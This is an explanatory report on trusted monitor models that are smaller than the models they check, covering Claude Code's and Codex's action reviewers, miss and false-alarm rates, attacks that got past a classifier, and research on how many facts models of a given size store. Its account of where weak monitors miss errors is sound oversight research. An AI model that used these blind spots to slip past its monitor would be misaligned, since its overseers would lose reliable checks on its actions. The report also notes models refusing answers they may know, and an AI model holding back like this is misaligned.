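# Knowledge Gaps in Small Trusted Models That Monitor Stronger Ones

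## What is a trusted monitor, and when does its verdict depend on what it knows?

Large language models now write code, run commands and draft reports faster than people can check the results, so developers often use another language model to check them. A monitor is a model that checks whether something is wrong with another model's output. Much of the literature calls it a judge or a verifier. The monitor is often smaller than the model it checks, and a smaller model stores fewer facts. This matters less for mistakes the monitor can find by careful reading alone than for those it can find only if it has already stored the correct answer.

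A monitor may read a finished answer, a piece of code, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, or a log of its actions. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), GPT-4o watched a stronger reasoning model as it trained on programming tasks, and received its written reasoning, actions and final output. The classifier in Claude Code, a coding agent, receives much less. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it reads the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run, but not the agent's own prose or the output of earlier commands. A code reviewer that OpenAI trained can search a whole repository and run the code, and this access raised both the share of real faults it found and the share of its complaints that were right.

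A monitor often returns a score for how suspicious an item looks, say from 0 to 100. The operators choose a threshold and flag everything above it. Some monitors instead return a single word, such as "block" or "allow".

### Why monitors are often small

A trusted model is one that its operators consider very unlikely to work against them, often because it is too weak to do so. Small or older models meet that description most easily, since weakness is the easiest way to be sure that a model is not scheming, according to the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They are also cheap to run. A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it.

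A monitor that reads all traffic raises the cost of every request. Researchers at Anthropic estimated the increase at about 25% when Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, served as a safety filter for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a cheaper design, in which lightweight classifiers screen all traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to more expensive classifiers.

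Claude Code's classifier is a well-documented case from daily use. In the agent's "auto mode" it reviews shell commands, network requests and other risky steps that would otherwise wait for the user's approval, and it blocks those that look destructive or go beyond what the user asked for. It ran at first on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range model. Anthropic's current documentation names Claude Sonnet 5 as the default for the review requests that Claude Code sends itself, even where the user has picked a larger model for the work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 paid testers, each of whom met one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary approval prompts. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time; the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. (The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them more careless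 than usual.)

Some developers choose a strong reviewer instead. The equivalent feature in OpenAI's coding agent Codex runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking at a low reasoning setting. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that more powerful models were better in their tests at spotting risk and working out what the user intended. They do not present the feature as protection against a scheming model.

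### Reasoning, supplied text and stored knowledge

*Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) sorts errors by whether they come from the model's reasoning, its handling of the instructions and context in the input, or the knowledge in its parameters. A monitor's ways of catching errors can be sorted the same way. It can reason, compare the output with text it is given, and draw on stored knowledge, meaning the facts it can recall from its parameters without looking anything up.

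Take an invented case. A user asks a strong model for a one-page profile of the Orlow Button Museum, a small and obscure place, and attaches the museum's visitor leaflet. The profile reads well and contains three mistakes:

- It lists last year's income as £18,400 from tickets, £6,250 from the shop and £3,900 from donations, with a total of £29,550.
- It gives Monday as the day the museum is closed. The leaflet gives Tuesday.
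- It gives 1931 as the founding year. The true year is 1926, which the leaflet does not mention.

A monitor can find the wrong total from the profile alone, because the three amounts add up to £28,550. To find the wrong closing day, it also needs the leaflet and must compare the two carefully. Nothing in either document conflicts with the founding year of 1931, which is plausible for such a museum. A monitor has grounds to object to it only if it already knows the right date, or knows enough about the museum to find 1931 odd.

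Whether a check requires stored knowledge depends on the situation as well as the claim. If the leaflet gave the founding year, the monitor could compare the profile's date against it. If the profile added that the museum celebrated its centenary in 2026, arithmetic would show that the two statements conflicted, but not which was wrong. If a sum involved an old local currency, the monitor would have to recall the conversion rate before it could add the amounts.

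*Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats knowledge and reasoning as two ends of a continuum. It defines knowledge retrieval as recalling information with little or no transformation, and reasoning as deriving information from what is available, through steps such as inference, calculation or comparison. By that definition, the closing day also requires a little reasoning, but the leaflet supplies the fact to reason with.

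The distinction matters for small monitors because knowledge tracks model size more closely than reasoning does. Across 16 models, Wang and colleagues found that knowledge scores rose more consistently with parameter count than reasoning scores did, and that some models with three or four billion parameters reasoned competitively. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in training data and design, so the comparison does not isolate size as the cause. *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Yang, 2025) used another method to separate the two abilities in 15 models, and also found that both improved with parameter count, knowledge more markedly.

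Extra thinking does little to make up for a missing fact. When Wang and colleagues prompted their 16 models to reason step by step, reasoning scores rose in 14 and knowledge scores in 9, but only the reasoning gain was statistically significant. So a small monitor with time to think will probably work out the museum's income correctly but still lack its opening date.

Benchmark designers also test these abilities separately. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) has one test for answering from memory, one for answering with a web search and one for keeping to a supplied text. The memory test includes the question of who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*, which a model can't work out by reasoning. Anthropic's *Understanding knowledge gaps in AI models* describes model knowledge as reliable on common topics and limited on rare, recent or niche ones.

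Models of every size lack facts that are private or only minutes old, such as which servers belong to the user's company or whether a folder holds unsaved work. Claude Code's classifier regularly has this problem. Anthropic writes that when it blocks one action after another, the usual reason is missing context about the user's infrastructure. After outside testers found attacks that got past the classifier, Anthropic strengthened it mainly by supplying more context, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate on the testers' synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Memorizing more facts would not have solved either problem. It also would not have prevented most of the misses that Anthropic examined on real commands, because the classifier had identified the danger correctly but misjudged, from text it already had, whether the user had consented to it.

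The museum's founding year, then, is an example of a narrower problem, in which a model could have stored a public fact, but this monitor did not, and nobody has supplied it. The monitor could report that it cannot tell whether the year is right. Language models often produce a confabulation instead, which is a fluent, confident statement made up in place of missing knowledge. Many papers call this hallucination, a looser word that also covers misreadings of a supplied text. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) uses the word in this looser sense. In a monitor's verdict, a confabulation usually appears as a reason. The monitor may state that the museum did open in 1931 and pass the error, or state just as confidently that it opened in 1938 and flag the error. The flag is then correct only by luck, because the monitor would have flagged the true year too.

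### How to count a monitor's mistakes

A false acceptance is passing a false claim as true; for a monitor, that is a miss. A false rejection is treating a true claim as false, in other words a false alarm. Suppose a monitor reads 100 faulty items and 100 sound ones, and flags 60 of the faulty and 20 of the sound. It has made 40 false acceptances and 20 false rejections. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items passed:

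(60% + 80%) / 2 = 70%

Chance is 50%. A monitor that flags everything also gets 50%, and so does one that flags nothing.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is also 70% here, but only because the two groups are equally large. In real use, faults are usually rare. If 10 items in 1,000 are faulty, a monitor that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) gives a less extreme example, in which 8.3% of responses broke the rules. One judge caught 76% of the violations and passed 85% of the sound responses; another caught 57% and passed 92%. The second judge has the higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, even though it misses more violations, but its balanced accuracy is lower, 75% to 81%.

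Collot and colleagues also show what a mediocre monitor does to comparisons between models. If a share x of a model's outputs is faulty, the monitor in the example above flags a share y:

y = 0.6x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.2 + 0.4x

The monitor flags 24% of outputs when 10% are faulty and 28% when 20% are faulty, so a ten-point difference in the fault rate produces only a four-point difference in the flag rate. This ratio, 0.4, is Youden's J, which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

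Balanced accuracy doesn't measure what share of the flagged items are actually faulty. If the same monitor reviews 1,000 items of which 10 are faulty, it will flag on average 6 faulty items and 198 sound ones, yet its balanced accuracy will still be 70%.

Operators can trade one kind of mistake for the other by moving the threshold, or by making the monitor more or less cautious. Claude Code's classifier makes a quick first pass, tuned to block when in doubt, and then reviews whatever that pass flagged more slowly. By Anthropic's count, the quick pass alone missed 6.6% of a set of real commands that overstepped what the user wanted and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, while the full process missed 17% and blocked 0.4%. The set of overstepping commands had only 52 items, so the miss rates are rough. Balanced accuracy is similar for both, at about 92% for the quick pass and 91% for the full process,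 because it gives both error rates equal weight. The slower review is still useful, because a tool that wrongly blocked one ordinary command in twelve would be tiresome to use.

An overall score also averages over kinds of fault. Suppose the 100 faulty items in the example were 60 wrong sums or contradicted details and 40 wrong dates for obscure museums. One monitor might catch all the wrong sums and contradictions but none of the wrong dates, while another might miss 40% of each kind. Both would score 70%. Supplying the correct dates could raise the first monitor's score to 90%, but the second would still miss 24 of the wrong sums and contradictions even with those dates.

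## How many facts can a model of a given size hold?

A small monitor may lack the museum's founding year because it has no room to store it or because training never put it there. To distinguish these explanations, researchers measure how many bits of information a model can store. Picking one of n equally likely answers takes log₂ n bits, so picking one of two takes one bit.

Suppose a village church dates from some year within a span of 500, and nothing else narrows it down. The exact year then carries

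log₂ 500 ≈ 9 bits

because nine yes-or-no questions, each halving the range, are enough to find it. A model may also store part of a fact. If it gives the correct year a probability of 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 500, its odds are 50 times better than a blind guess, which is worth log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits. A checker that only has to recognise the right year can manage with fewer than nine bits, if it may also accept some wrong ones.

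### Two bits per parameter

Nobody knows how many separate facts a real body of text contains, or how many of them a model could have guessed. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore invented their facts. They generated sets of 10,000 to 20 million people, drew each name from a pool of 160 million, and filled in the rest at random from fixed lists:

| Attribute | Possible values | Bits |
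|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
| Field of study | 100 | 6.64 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| City of work | follows from employer | 0 |

Excluding the name, the facts about each person amount to about 47.6 bits. The city of work adds nothing to this total because the employer determines it.

A program turned each profile into an English paragraph, varying the wording and sentence order each time the profile appeared. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters only on these paragraphs. Most of the models followed the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model.

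To find out how much a model had stored, they worked backwards from its predictions. The idea is easiest to see with N facts that each have T equally likely values. There are T^N possible sets of such facts. If a model can learn any of these sets perfectly, training must leave its parameters in a different state for each one. The parameters therefore need at least T^N possible states, which takes N log₂ T bits. The theorem in the paper extends this to models that make mistakes, and that also have to learn which names exist. For the biographies it gives, without some small terms:

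bits stored ≥ N log₂(N₀ / e^a) + N log₂(S₀ / e^b)

Here N is the number of people, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), and S₀ is the number of possible profiles (about 2^47.6). The letters a and b stand for the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy loss) on names and on profiles. A model that predicts every profile perfectly has b = 0 and counts as storing all 47.6 bits per person, while one that guesses at random counts as storing none. The formula gives a lower bound because the model may hold other information, such as English grammar, that the formula leaves out.

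When each fact had appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Ordinary models also learned nearly all of the data when it contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter. Facts about a million invented people, including their names, amount to about 55 million bits, so a model with about 30 million parameters can hold them. Changing the depth or width, or switching to the newer LLaMA or Mistral designs, made little difference.

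A monitor has to be able to use a fact, not just recite the sentence that contained it. Allen-Zhu and Li tested whether their models could do this by training them further on questions about half of the people and then asking about the other half. The models could answer questions about nearly everyone whose details they had memorized, except at the limit of capacity, where accuracy was lower by a factor of about 1.2. This required varied wording in the training biographies. In Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier work, models that had seen only one fixed biography per person could recite it but answered almost no questions about it.

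### Repetition, precision and junk

The 2-bit figure holds under good conditions. The table shows how it changes under others. Some entries are calculated from ratios that Allen-Zhu and Li report.

| Training and storage | Bits per parameter, roughly |
|---|---|
| 1,000 appearances of each fact | 2 |
| 100 appearances | 1 |
| 1,000 appearances, parameters then rounded to 8 bits | 2 |
| 1,000 appearances, parameters then rounded to 4 bits | 0.7 |
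| Mixture of 32 experts, 1,000 appearances | 1.5 |
| Seven-eighths junk text, 100 appearances | 0.05 |
| Seven-eighths junk text, 1,000 appearances | 0.8 |
| Seven-eighths junk text, 100 appearances, useful text marked | 0.5 |

Developers often round a model's parameters to fewer digits after training to save memory. Rounding from 16 bits to 8 removed almost none of a model's knowledge, but rounding to 4 removed about two-thirds. A 4-bit model with twice as many parameters uses as much memory as an 8-bit one, but by these figures it would hold 30% less knowledge. The experiments used only one rounding tool, and the paper suggests that rounding during training might do better.

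In a mixture-of-experts model, each word passes through only a few of many parallel sub-networks. The version in the table used 8.8% of its parameters at a time but still stored about three-quarters as much per parameter as an ordinary model. So the number of facts such a model can store depends mainly on its total size, while the compute needed to run it depends more on how many parameters it uses at a time. This makes the design attractive for a monitor if the operators have enough memory to hold all the sub-networks.

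The junk text described 100 million other invented people, most of whom appeared at most once. It cut the storage of useful facts twentyfold when those facts appeared 100 times. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm. Putting a marker at the start of every useful paragraph reduced the loss from twentyfold to twofold. In practice, the web address of a reliable site such as Wikipedia could serve as the marker.

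### Why another estimate gives 3.6 bits

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated that a model can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. (The paper appeared at ICML 2026 as *How much can language models memorize?*.) They trained small GPT-2-style models on strings of 64 tokens, which are words or word fragments. They drew each token at random from a list of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits, each string carried 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and there was no pattern to learn.

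"How much do language models memorize?" measures memorization by compression. The better a model predicts each next token in a string, the fewer bits it takes to store the string using the model, and the paper counts the bits saved as memorized information. As the training set grew, the total saving rose and then levelled off, and the paper takes the highest level as the model's capacity. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

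Random strings test something close to raw storage, because the model sees each string in the same form every time and every token counts towards the total. In the biographies, only names and attributes count, although the model must also learn the English around them and connect different wordings of the same fact. Neither paper tests how much each difference contributes to the gap. The 2-bit figure is the better guide for a monitor, which has to match claims against facts it learned in different wording.

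More recent measurements vary more. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) found 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter with random binary sequences in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits per parameter in a random-label test modelled on that of Morris and colleagues.

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained models on random subject-relation-object facts, with up to 40,000 repetitions. On the larger data sets, the models stored 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, close to the biography result. But the researchers dispute that capacity grows only in proportion to size. Their models had an embedding table, which gives every entity its own row of parameters, and the rest of the network needed to grow much more slowly than the number of facts. However, the table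 made up 99% of parameters in their largest test, and a monitor's size normally includes it, so proportional growth with total size is still a reasonable working rule, though the constant depends on the set-up.

### From bits to gigabytes

Eight bits make a byte. At 2 bits per parameter, the capacities of a small and a very large model are:

8 billion × 2 = 16 billion bits = 2 gigabytes

1 trillion × 2 = 2 trillion bits = 250 gigabytes

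The 8-billion-parameter model could hold about 1.8 billion church dates at nine bits each, if it didn't also have to record which church each date belongs to. The larger model could hold 125 times as many. A mixture of experts with a trillion parameters in total could hold about 190 gigabytes. These capacities would halve for facts that appeared only 100 times in training.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models on a real table of 10 million companies and on Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as item, property and value. They measured how many facts each model could be trained on and still recall 95% of them exactly. This number rose linearly with model size. Extending that trend, they estimated that a model would need about 1 trillion parameters, not counting embeddings, to memorize all 15 billion Wikidata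 facts in 100 passes over the data.

That is an extrapolation from models of at most half a billion parameters, and it's probably too high. It works out to 67 parameters per fact. If each parameter holds one bit, as in the biography result for 100 appearances, that is 67 bits per fact, more than a whole invented profile needs. Basareh and colleagues object that the training was too short and only partly tuned, and the paper's own curves show capacity still rising until about 1,000 passes. But even if the estimate were much lower, a small model couldn't hold all of Wikidata, because 16 billion bits is roughly one bit per fact.

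### Why small models lack facts they have room for

Allen-Zhu and Li were more hopeful about a smaller body of knowledge. They believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is the capacity of a model with 7 billion parameters. This is a rough estimate that assumes 20.5 billion words hold less than 0.7 bits of knowledge each, on average. Even if they are right, models of this size lack many facts found in Wikipedia.

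Capacity describes what a model can hold after ideal training on facts alone. How much of that capacity a released model has filled is a separate question, which two 2026 papers approach through recall. *Predictable Confabulations* relates recall to model size and topic frequency, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* uses factual knowledge to estimate a model's size.

Ordinary training repeats most facts too rarely for a model to recall them accurately. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a single pass through a large web collection might show a model the capital of the United States a million times. But the founding year of a small museum may appear on only a handful of pages. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, models that had seen each fact fewer than about 35 times recalled almost none accurately. Later training also erased earlier facts. A model trained only on book authors recalled 76%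 of them, but after further training on company locations, it recalled none.

Small models have more trouble than large ones learning material that is rarely repeated in training. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied this in simple networks that learned many tasks at once. After training on an example of a rare task, a small network briefly encoded the task but lost it again as training on common tasks resumed. A larger network had already learned the common tasks so well that they caused only weak updates, so what it had learned of the rare task survived until the next example. The team then trained language models of 4 million to 4 billion parameters on ordinary text with new tasks mixed in, and only the larger ones learned the rare, complex tasks. These experiments tested tasks rather than single facts, but Nguyen and colleagues found that larger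 models also needed fewer repetitions to memorize a random sequence.

The rest of the training text also takes up capacity that a model could use for facts. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed 320,000 invented biographies into ordinary web text. By the 2-bit rule, a model with 70 million parameters could hold several times that many. But when biographies made up 20% of the text, it learned almost none of them, even after each had appeared about 3,000 times in training. Recall began to rise once their share passed 30%.

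Gu and colleagues compare training to packing a knapsack. Training reduces the model's average prediction error, so a limited capacity goes first to whatever reduces that error most. Grammar and common patterns help with almost every sentence, while a rare fact helps with very few. Below a certain frequency, a fact isn't worth its space. Their theory predicts how this threshold frequency f falls as the model's capacity M grows:

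f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

where α describes how quickly larger models improve on web text. In their experiments the exponent α + 1 came to about 1.15. A model ten times larger could therefore learn facts about 14 times rarer.

This result appears to conflict with the junk-text experiment, in which 1,000 appearances restored most of the lost storage. The results probably differ because the junk consisted of random details about people who barely recurred, so a model gained nothing by storing them. Web text is full of patterns worth storing, which compete with facts for capacity. Lu and colleagues observed this competition directly. When they trained models on facts alongside two language skills, judging whether one sentence follows from another and classifying product reviews, the models memorized fewer facts than they did without the skills.

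Ye, Feldman and Talwar found in *Cram Less to Fit More* (2026) that a model trained on more facts than it can hold recalls fewer than its capacity allows. The shortfall grows when a few facts are very common and most are rare, as in real text.

Finally, developers commonly remove duplicate passages from training text. *FictionalQA* (2025) cites several studies in which this reduced memorization and often made the model better overall. Removing duplicates eliminates most repetitions of a fact that exists mainly as copies of a single page, but not of a fact that many pages state in different words.

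The volume of training text has a similar effect. Morris and colleagues consider a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. By their estimate, the model can store 3.6 gigabytes, roughly one two-thousandth of that. When they trained models on real text, the models memorized individual passages less once the data exceeded their capacity, and relied more on general patterns. With enough deduplicated text, the models completed passages from training no more often than passages they had never seen. Relying on general patterns is good for fluent writing and reasoning, but it doesn't preserve rare details, such as a date that appeared only twice in the training text.

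Much of the shortage therefore comes from how developers train small models, and they can reduce it for a chosen subject by changing the training data. Gu and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter model on web text and 1.28 million biographies, and it recalled almost nothing about the people. When they discarded half of the biographies, so that the rest appeared more often, recall rose to 37%. In another test, they rewrote Wikipedia biographies as short records of name, birth date and occupation, and added these to the originals without increasing the total share of biographical text. The model learned up to 20 times as many facts.

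## Do newer small models know more than older ones?

In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) found that about every three months, developers could match the best open models with half as many parameters. The evidence so far is that this trend applies to reasoning and coding but hardly to knowledge of obscure facts, which still depends mostly on model size. An operator whose monitor knows too little therefore probably can't fix the problem by waiting for next year's model.

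### The Densing Law

Xiao and colleagues define a model's capability density as a ratio:

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

The effective number is how many parameters a model from a fixed reference series would need to get the same benchmark score. A model with 2 billion parameters that does as well as a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. Across 29 open models, the highest density rose exponentially with release date:

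ln(highest density) = 0.007 × days + constant

so it doubled every ln 2 / 0.007 ≈ 99 days, or 3.3 months. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released in February 2024, matched the four-month-older Mistral-7B with about 35% of its parameters. A later count by the same team, which Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* describes, covers February 2023 to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months.

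These scores come from five benchmarks: one of exam questions in many subjects, one of logic puzzles, one of competition mathematics and two of programming tasks. Only the exam questions depend heavily on knowledge, most of it textbook knowledge. Xiao and colleagues warn that the growth rate depends on the choice of benchmarks.

### 1,400 questions in seven tiers

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a 2026 study by Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI (not the Li of the biography experiments), tests models on facts they cannot work out. Li removed questions that a model could answer by arithmetic or applying a rule. GPT-5 wrote 401 of the 1,400 questions, but about 82% of the questions it wrote were easy, no matter how obscure the prompt asked them to be. Most of the harder questions therefore come from databases. Wikidata supplied 557, many of them about when a university, museum or town was founded.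 Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

Li used six "landmark" models of increasing size to sort the questions into seven tiers of 200. Each question went into the tier of the smallest landmark that answered it correctly, or into tier 7 if none did. Li discarded the roughly 15% of candidate questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong.

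The table gives an example from each tier, the average gain from a tenfold increase in parameters, and the scores of two Anthropic models, the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the large Claude Opus 4.6.

| Tier | Example | Smallest landmark to answer | Gain per tenfold, points | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 7.2 | 99% | 100% |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 14.4 | 98% | 99% |
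| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | Qwen 3, 32 billion | 27.5 | 74% | 99% |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | Qwen 3, 235 billion | 29.7 | 46% | 96% |
| 5 | Founding year of the town of Eliot, Maine | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 22.4 | 8% | 77% |
| 6 | Founding year of the Museu da Misericórdia | Gemini 3.1 Pro, undisclosed | 7.7 | 2% | 33% |
| 7 | Country in which Tadekho Hill lies | None | 2.2 | 1% | 10% |

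A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores, with wrong answers and refusals both counting as zero. Li removed 89 faulty or ambiguous questions and then compared 93 open models from 19 developers, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Their scores lay close to a straight line:

score = 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Size accounted for 91% of the variation. Take a monitor with 20 billion parameters that checks a model with 2 trillion:

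monitor: 24.2 + 15.9 × 1.30 ≈ 45%

stronger model: 24.2 + 15.9 × 3.30 ≈ 77%

The difference is about 32 points, because a hundredfold difference in size is two tenfold steps of 15.9 points each.

Anthropic does not publish its models' sizes, but the gap between the two tested is similar, with Haiku 4.5 scoring 47.1% and Opus 4.6 scoring 73.5%. Nearly two-thirds of the gap comes from tiers 4 and 5. Both models answer almost everything in the first two tiers, so they would score about the same on a test of common reference facts. Tier 7 is also little use for comparing them, because a good part of the scores there comes from lucky guesses. SmolLM2-360M, which has 360 million parameters, scored 18% in that tier, more than Opus 4.6.

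### Fast gains in reasoning, slow gains in facts

To look for progress over time, Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and fitted their scores to size and release date together. At a fixed size, scores rose by 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to +0.33. In this group, a tenfold increase in parameters was worth 14.9 points. If density for facts had doubled every 3.5 months, the monthly gain would have been ten times as large:

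14.9 × log₁₀ 2 / 3.5 ≈ 1.3 points

Li ran the same kind of analysis on scores that developers had published for other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Open models | Gain at fixed size, points a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science reasoning | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | Harder exam questions, with more reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 30 | 0.58 |
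| Li's questions | Facts, from common to very obscure | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | 10 | 0.03 |

Over a year, that is about 24 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.6 on Li's questions. A new small model can therefore match an old large one at reasoning and still lack many of its facts. Li mentions that a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 can equal a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU. But in tier 4 of the factual test, the older Llama 3 70B answered 72% of questions correctly, while the recent Qwen3.5 9B answered 28%, even when it reasoned before answering.

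A slow improvement is still possible. At the top of the confidence interval, models would gain 4 points a year, slightly less than they gain from doubling in size. When Li left out the six smallest models, the estimate rose to 0.20 points a month and came close to statistical significance. Even at 4 points a year, a 20-billion-parameter monitor would need eight years to reach the current score of the 2-trillion-parameter model.

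Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis on the first version of Li's data, and the result held. They allowed for differences between developers and between model families, and left out the thinking variants and the open landmark models. In every case, the trend stayed within 0.4 points a month of zero. They add that Li's result limits the Densing Law but doesn't refute it, because Xiao and colleagues did not intend the law to cover recall of facts.

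Li argues that better training can fit reasoning into fewer parameters because reasoning is a procedure, whereas no procedure yields the founding year of a town. This explains why there must be a limit to how many facts a small model can hold, but not why small models are still below that limit and have made so little progress towards it. Developers' priorities probably matter too. One commenter on Sturb and LawrenceC's post expects developers to find training on the rarest facts less worthwhile than synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

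Some models know far more than their size would suggest. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters but scored 74.8%, the score the fitted line predicts for a model with 1.5 trillion. Qwen3.5 27B scored like a model twice its size. But some older models, including Llama 3 8B, also scored higher than the line predicts for their size, so these exceptions aren't good evidence of a trend.

### Scores of current small models

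Scores changed little across three generations of similarly sized Google Gemma models. Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B answered 65%, 64% and 68% of tier 3 questions correctly, and 32%, 36% and 34% of tier 4 questions.

The next table gives scores for small models current in mid-2026. It ends with two larger models for comparison: Claude Sonnet 5, the default reviewer in Claude Code, and GPT-5.4, whose thinking version reviews actions in Codex.

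| Model | Parameters, billions | Overall | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | Undisclosed | 40.0% | 59% | 25% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-20b, thinking | 20 | 43.5% | 64% | 26% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, thinking | 9 | 44.1% | 68% | 28% | 8% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 26 | 45.2% | 62% | 35% | 10% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 30 | 45.2% | 67% | 31% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 47.0% | 68% | 34% | 13% |
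| Qwen3.5 27B, thinking | 27 | 51.8% | 84% | 49% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Undisclosed | 64.4% | 91% | 82% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Undisclosed | 68.2% | 99% | 89% | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 | Undisclosed | 72.3% | 97% | 91% | 72% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 62.2%, more than all but the last three. Some monitors in use know more facts than the smallest models here. A monitor running Sonnet 5 knows most of tier 4, whereas one running gpt-oss-20b knows about a quarter of it.

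Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 4 billion of its parameters at a time (its active parameters). It scored nearly as well as the ordinary 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 and much better than the ordinary Gemma 3 4B, which got 33.0%. Across 41 mixture-of-experts models, total parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41%, which agrees with the biography experiments. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that these percentages exaggerate the difference, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range lowers the share of variation that active parameters can account for. When they predicted each count from a model's score, the typical error was a factor of 1.69 for active parameters and 1.49 for total parameters.

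Longer thinking adds little on average. Li compared 30 models with and without thinking and found an average gain of 2.3 points, mostly in tiers 3 and 4, with none in tier 7. Individual results ranged from a loss of 11.0 points to a gain of 17.3, partly because thinking makes some models more likely to refuse. Haiku 4.5 rose from 47.1% to 50.8% with thinking, still far below Opus 4.6's score without it.

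### Refusals and other sources of error

Refusals lower these scores, because a model that knows an answer but declines to give it gets no credit. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, against 72.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier 5 questions, while 3.7 Sonnet refused 15%. Li suspects Sonnet 4 still knew many of the answers, but the test can't confirm this.

The same problem affects the comparison between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Haiku declined to answer about 80% of tier 5 questions, so some of the 26-point gap may come from caution. But caution can't explain the low scores of small models in general, because Gemma 3 27B almost never declined. It got 36% of tier 4 right and 64% wrong, and its overall score of 46.5% was close to Haiku's.

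A model's score also predicts its size only roughly. When Li predicted the size of each open model from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two and 86% within a factor of three. The 90% prediction range extends to a factor of 3.2 in either direction, or about 8 points on the test. Two models of the same size can therefore differ noticeably in what they know, so an operator choosing between models would do better to test them than to compare parameter counts.

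Estimates for the largest closed models are even less certain. The first version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC found that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or wrong, and that the code raised negative tier scores to zero although the paper said it did not. After they corrected both problems, the estimate fell to 1.5 trillion. Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and agreed that the method could not yet size closed models reliably. The revised version uses simpler scoring and a cleaned set of questions, and estimates 4.7 trillion. Of these issues, only the faulty questions affect the scores of models whose size is public, and removing them made the fit slightly tighter.

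### How often training text states a fact

Li's tiers measure a fact's obscurity by which models get it wrong. How often the fact appears in the training text is a more direct measure. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compares this frequency with accuracy in OLMo, an open model with public training data. At six points during training, the chance of a correct answer increased roughly with the logarithm of the fact's frequency. This relationship appeared early and strengthened as training continued.

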